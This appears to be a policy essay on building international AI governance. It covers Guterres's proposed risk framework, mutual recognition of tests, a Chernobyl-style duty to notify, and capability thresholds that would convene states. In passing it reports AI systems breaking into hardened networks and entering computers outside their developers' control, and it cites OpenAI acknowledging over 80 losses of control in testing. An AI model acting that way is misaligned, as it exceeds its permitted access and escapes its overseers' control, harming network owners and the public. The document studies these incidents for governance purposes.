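At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise take part. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)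 reported that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year.

Guterres bases his argument on legitimacy. He said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If only wealthy states wrote the framework, the others would have little reason to report incidents or keep out unsafe models. He also thinks that power is moving from states to a few companies and individuals, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War are not equipped for this.

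A framework does not have to be a new organization. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states should use the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel to agree on common baselines and methods of verifying risks. That would give the two bodies more to do, but under their current mandates neither could provide the independent oversight he wants, because the panel has no right to inspect anything and the Dialogue meets for only two days a year.

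The timetable is ambitious but possible. The Dialogue meets again in May 2027, and the General Assembly's review of both bodies begins that September, so a draft could be ready when states have to decide the bodies' future anyway. The politics are less favorable, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and the United States has said it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

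### The objection from rival security blocs

*High vs. Low AGI* holds that commercial AI has a regime complex but strategic and military AI does not, so both sides of this debate may have misunderstood the subject. The paper draws on a study of EU-Russia relations by the political scientist Tom Casier. Trade and energy links survived for years while security relations collapsed, and this practical cooperation did little to reduce the rivalry. Conflict could still spread from security to trade and energy, as it did when governments imposed sanctions.

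If AI follows the same pattern, American and Chinese engineers might agree on testing standards while their governments continued to race. This is a serious challenge to Roberts and colleagues, who expect small steps in many forums to build trust over time. The objection has some support, since the UN panel and the Dialogue must leave out military AI and the EU's AI Act exempts it.

The two kinds of AI are hard to separate in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra is a commercial product, yet it broke into a hardened network that British officials had helped design. A rule on how companies train and test such models would also affect strategic capabilities, unless governments secretly trained equally strong models. Security establishments also accept some obligations toward their rivals, as the Soviet and American notification centers showed. The objection is most convincing when applied to limits on the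 race and least convincing when applied to warnings, which can benefit both blocs. Whether someone is required to perform each task matters more than whether the result is called a regime complex.

Existing bodies could take responsibility for some tasks without a world agency. Four ways to link these bodies recur in the proposals, and they differ considerably in what they require of governments.

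### A coordinator

The existing bodies have no coordinator. A coordinator could keep a list of tasks, ask a suitable body to lead on each, and publish which tasks no body had taken on. It would probably also improve handoffs between bodies that already want to cooperate, for instance by maintaining a directory of whom to call in each country.

Roberts and colleagues propose that the OECD do part of this work as a stopgap. It could publish indicators of good governance and recommendations on specific harms, much as it does on economic policy. Since China is not an OECD member, they suggest that the G20, which includes both China and the United States, delegate particular projects to the OECD. They doubt that the G20 would agree, given the rivalry between its members and China's preference for the UN.

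Their precedent is international tax policy. In 2021, more than 130 countries, including China, agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies in OECD-led talks backed by the G20. The United States later rejected the deal and obtained an exemption for American multinationals from its main provisions. The OECD wrote detailed rules and won wide support for them, but could not hold its most powerful member to the agreement.

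A G20 mandate needs consensus, so the United States or China could block it, while a smaller coordinator needs only its partners' consent. The safety institutes could choose their own coordinator now, and Britain already coordinates their network. But orchestration in climate policy has depended on willing partners, and an AI coordinator would have no more power than its climate counterparts over a developer or government that refused to take part.

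### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test results without requiring the tests to be repeated. Chemical safety offers a good model. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed common test guidelines and good laboratory practice, which national inspectors check. Countries outside the OECD can join, as India, Brazil and South Africa have. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical.

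For AI, this would connect testers who have access to models with regulators who have power over them. If the European Commission had to consider findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, it could open an investigation based on a British test without negotiating its own access to the model. Only the two authorities would need to consent, although a developer might refuse to let the institute share confidential results, or refuse to be tested.

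Governments are slowly moving to link existing bodies. Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent on 12 November to cooperate more closely on testing models and other matters. According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), the statement is nonbinding and a more specific memorandum should follow. The Norwegian partner is an office that promotes responsible AI, so the arrangement would link two bodies that cannot restrict a model. It would achieve less than a link between a tester and a regulator.

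If countries recognize each other's test results and a pass in one counts everywhere, developers will look for the most lenient tester. Authorities could instead recognize only adverse findings, so that a failure anywhere required a response everywhere, but this would raise the risk of false alarms. If three independent testers each wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An automatic ban would therefore stop many safe models. A duty to review the finding and publish a decision would do much less harm when the finding was wrong.

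Recognition would do nothing about models that no recognized tester has seen, including those that a developer keeps for its own research.

### A duty to notify other states

When the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbors nothing. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Experts met in Vienna in July and August to draft a treaty, and states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It entered into force on 27 October, only six months after the explosion. The Soviet Union joined before the end of the year, China in 1987 and the United States in 1988.

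The convention obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may release radioactive material across a border and could affect their safety. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident to the IAEA and to the countries at risk, which it can notify directly or through the IAEA. Each party also names a contact point that is available around the clock.

Several things made this speed possible. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, so the experts had a text to work from. States kept notification of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, left the threshold of "radiological safety significance" undefined, and included no penalty for failing to notify. An attempt to conceal an accident had also just failed publicly, because radiation had crossed the border.

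Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A similar treaty for AI would close the gap in warning other states, since the US–China channel covers only two countries. At the same pace, governments would adopt it by 21 December 2026, five months after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. By November, the signatories of the Paris Call had agreed only to explore whether a mechanism would help.

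The delay is partly understandable. In 1986 the state that had to report also owned the reactor, but a government today may not know what has happened inside a private company. A treaty would therefore need national laws that made developers report quickly. According to the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Paris Call usefully adds a promise by governments to provide secure and confidential channels for employees who want to raise concerns about systemic risks.

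Requiring notice only after serious damage would miss the break-ins of 2026. A better trigger might be that an AI system had entered computers outside its developer's control without permission. That would clearly have covered Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases, but it's less clear that it would have covered the German wiki, because posting on a wiki may not require anyone's permission. Guterres also wants transparency about near misses. OpenAI alone has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during tests, so urgent notice of every one could make the important warnings easy to overlook. Near misses might go into a monthly summary instead.

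The United States and China would have to consent for the duty to reach the most advanced developers. The duty is less demanding than a limit on development, because it requires disclosing an accident but not stopping a project. Other countries could begin without them and cover at least the developers and victims in their own territory.

Experience with the nuclear convention suggests that some gaps would remain. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state notified the others of one. An AI incident leaves no radioactive cloud for foreign stations to detect, so a state could keep quiet about it with less risk of exposure. A warning also does not stop an incident from spreading, and a country without a capable response team might not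 know how to act on the warning.

### Capability thresholds that convene states

The Finnish–Norwegian call also suggests that states meet when models cross agreed capability thresholds. One threshold could be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. This would partly close the gap in agreeing on limits, since no one is currently required to bring governments together when a model becomes much more dangerous.

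States would have to agree on who decides that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer usually knows first. If governments had agreed to meet whenever a company could not rule out that its model had reached the highest level on the company's own risk scale, OpenAI's statement before the release of GPT-6 Astra would have triggered a meeting. But a company could avoid the meeting by changing its scale, so public testing bodies should probably be able to call one too.

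A threshold also has to leave governments time to act. Suppose they need eight months to meet, negotiate and put a safeguard into effect. At the UN panel's rate of one doubling every four to seven months, the length of the software tasks that agents can handle would grow by a factor of about 2.2 to 4 in that time. To have the safeguard in place before agents could handle 100-hour tasks, governments would have to start meeting when agents could handle tasks of about 25 to 45 hours. Many governments would find it hard to take costly steps against a danger that had not yet appeared.

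The World Health Organization (WHO) has a comparable procedure for epidemics, and COVID-19 showed its limits. The WHO's emergency committee first met on 22 January 2020 and could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January, but many governments did little for another month or more.

States' consent is hardest to get for this proposal. A meeting without the United States and China could discuss the strongest models but not restrain them, and both governments would have to let someone measure the capabilities of their developers' models. Either might suspect the other of hiding a more capable military system. A state that feared the consequences of reaching the threshold could also avoid testing its models thoroughly, so that they never officially reached it.

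States could agree in advance on a default, such as a 60-day wait before a developer used the new model to build its successor, which would apply unless the meeting decided otherwise. Under a similar WTO rule, a panel's ruling in a dispute takes effect if nobody appeals, unless all the members agree to reject it. The default would restrain developers even if the meeting reached no agreement, so a single reluctant state could no longer prevent action by refusing to agree. The United States and China would have to accept a limit before they knew which of them it would hurt more. That may be easier to negotiate while both are uncertain about who will cross the threshold first, but neither has publicly offered to accept such a limit.
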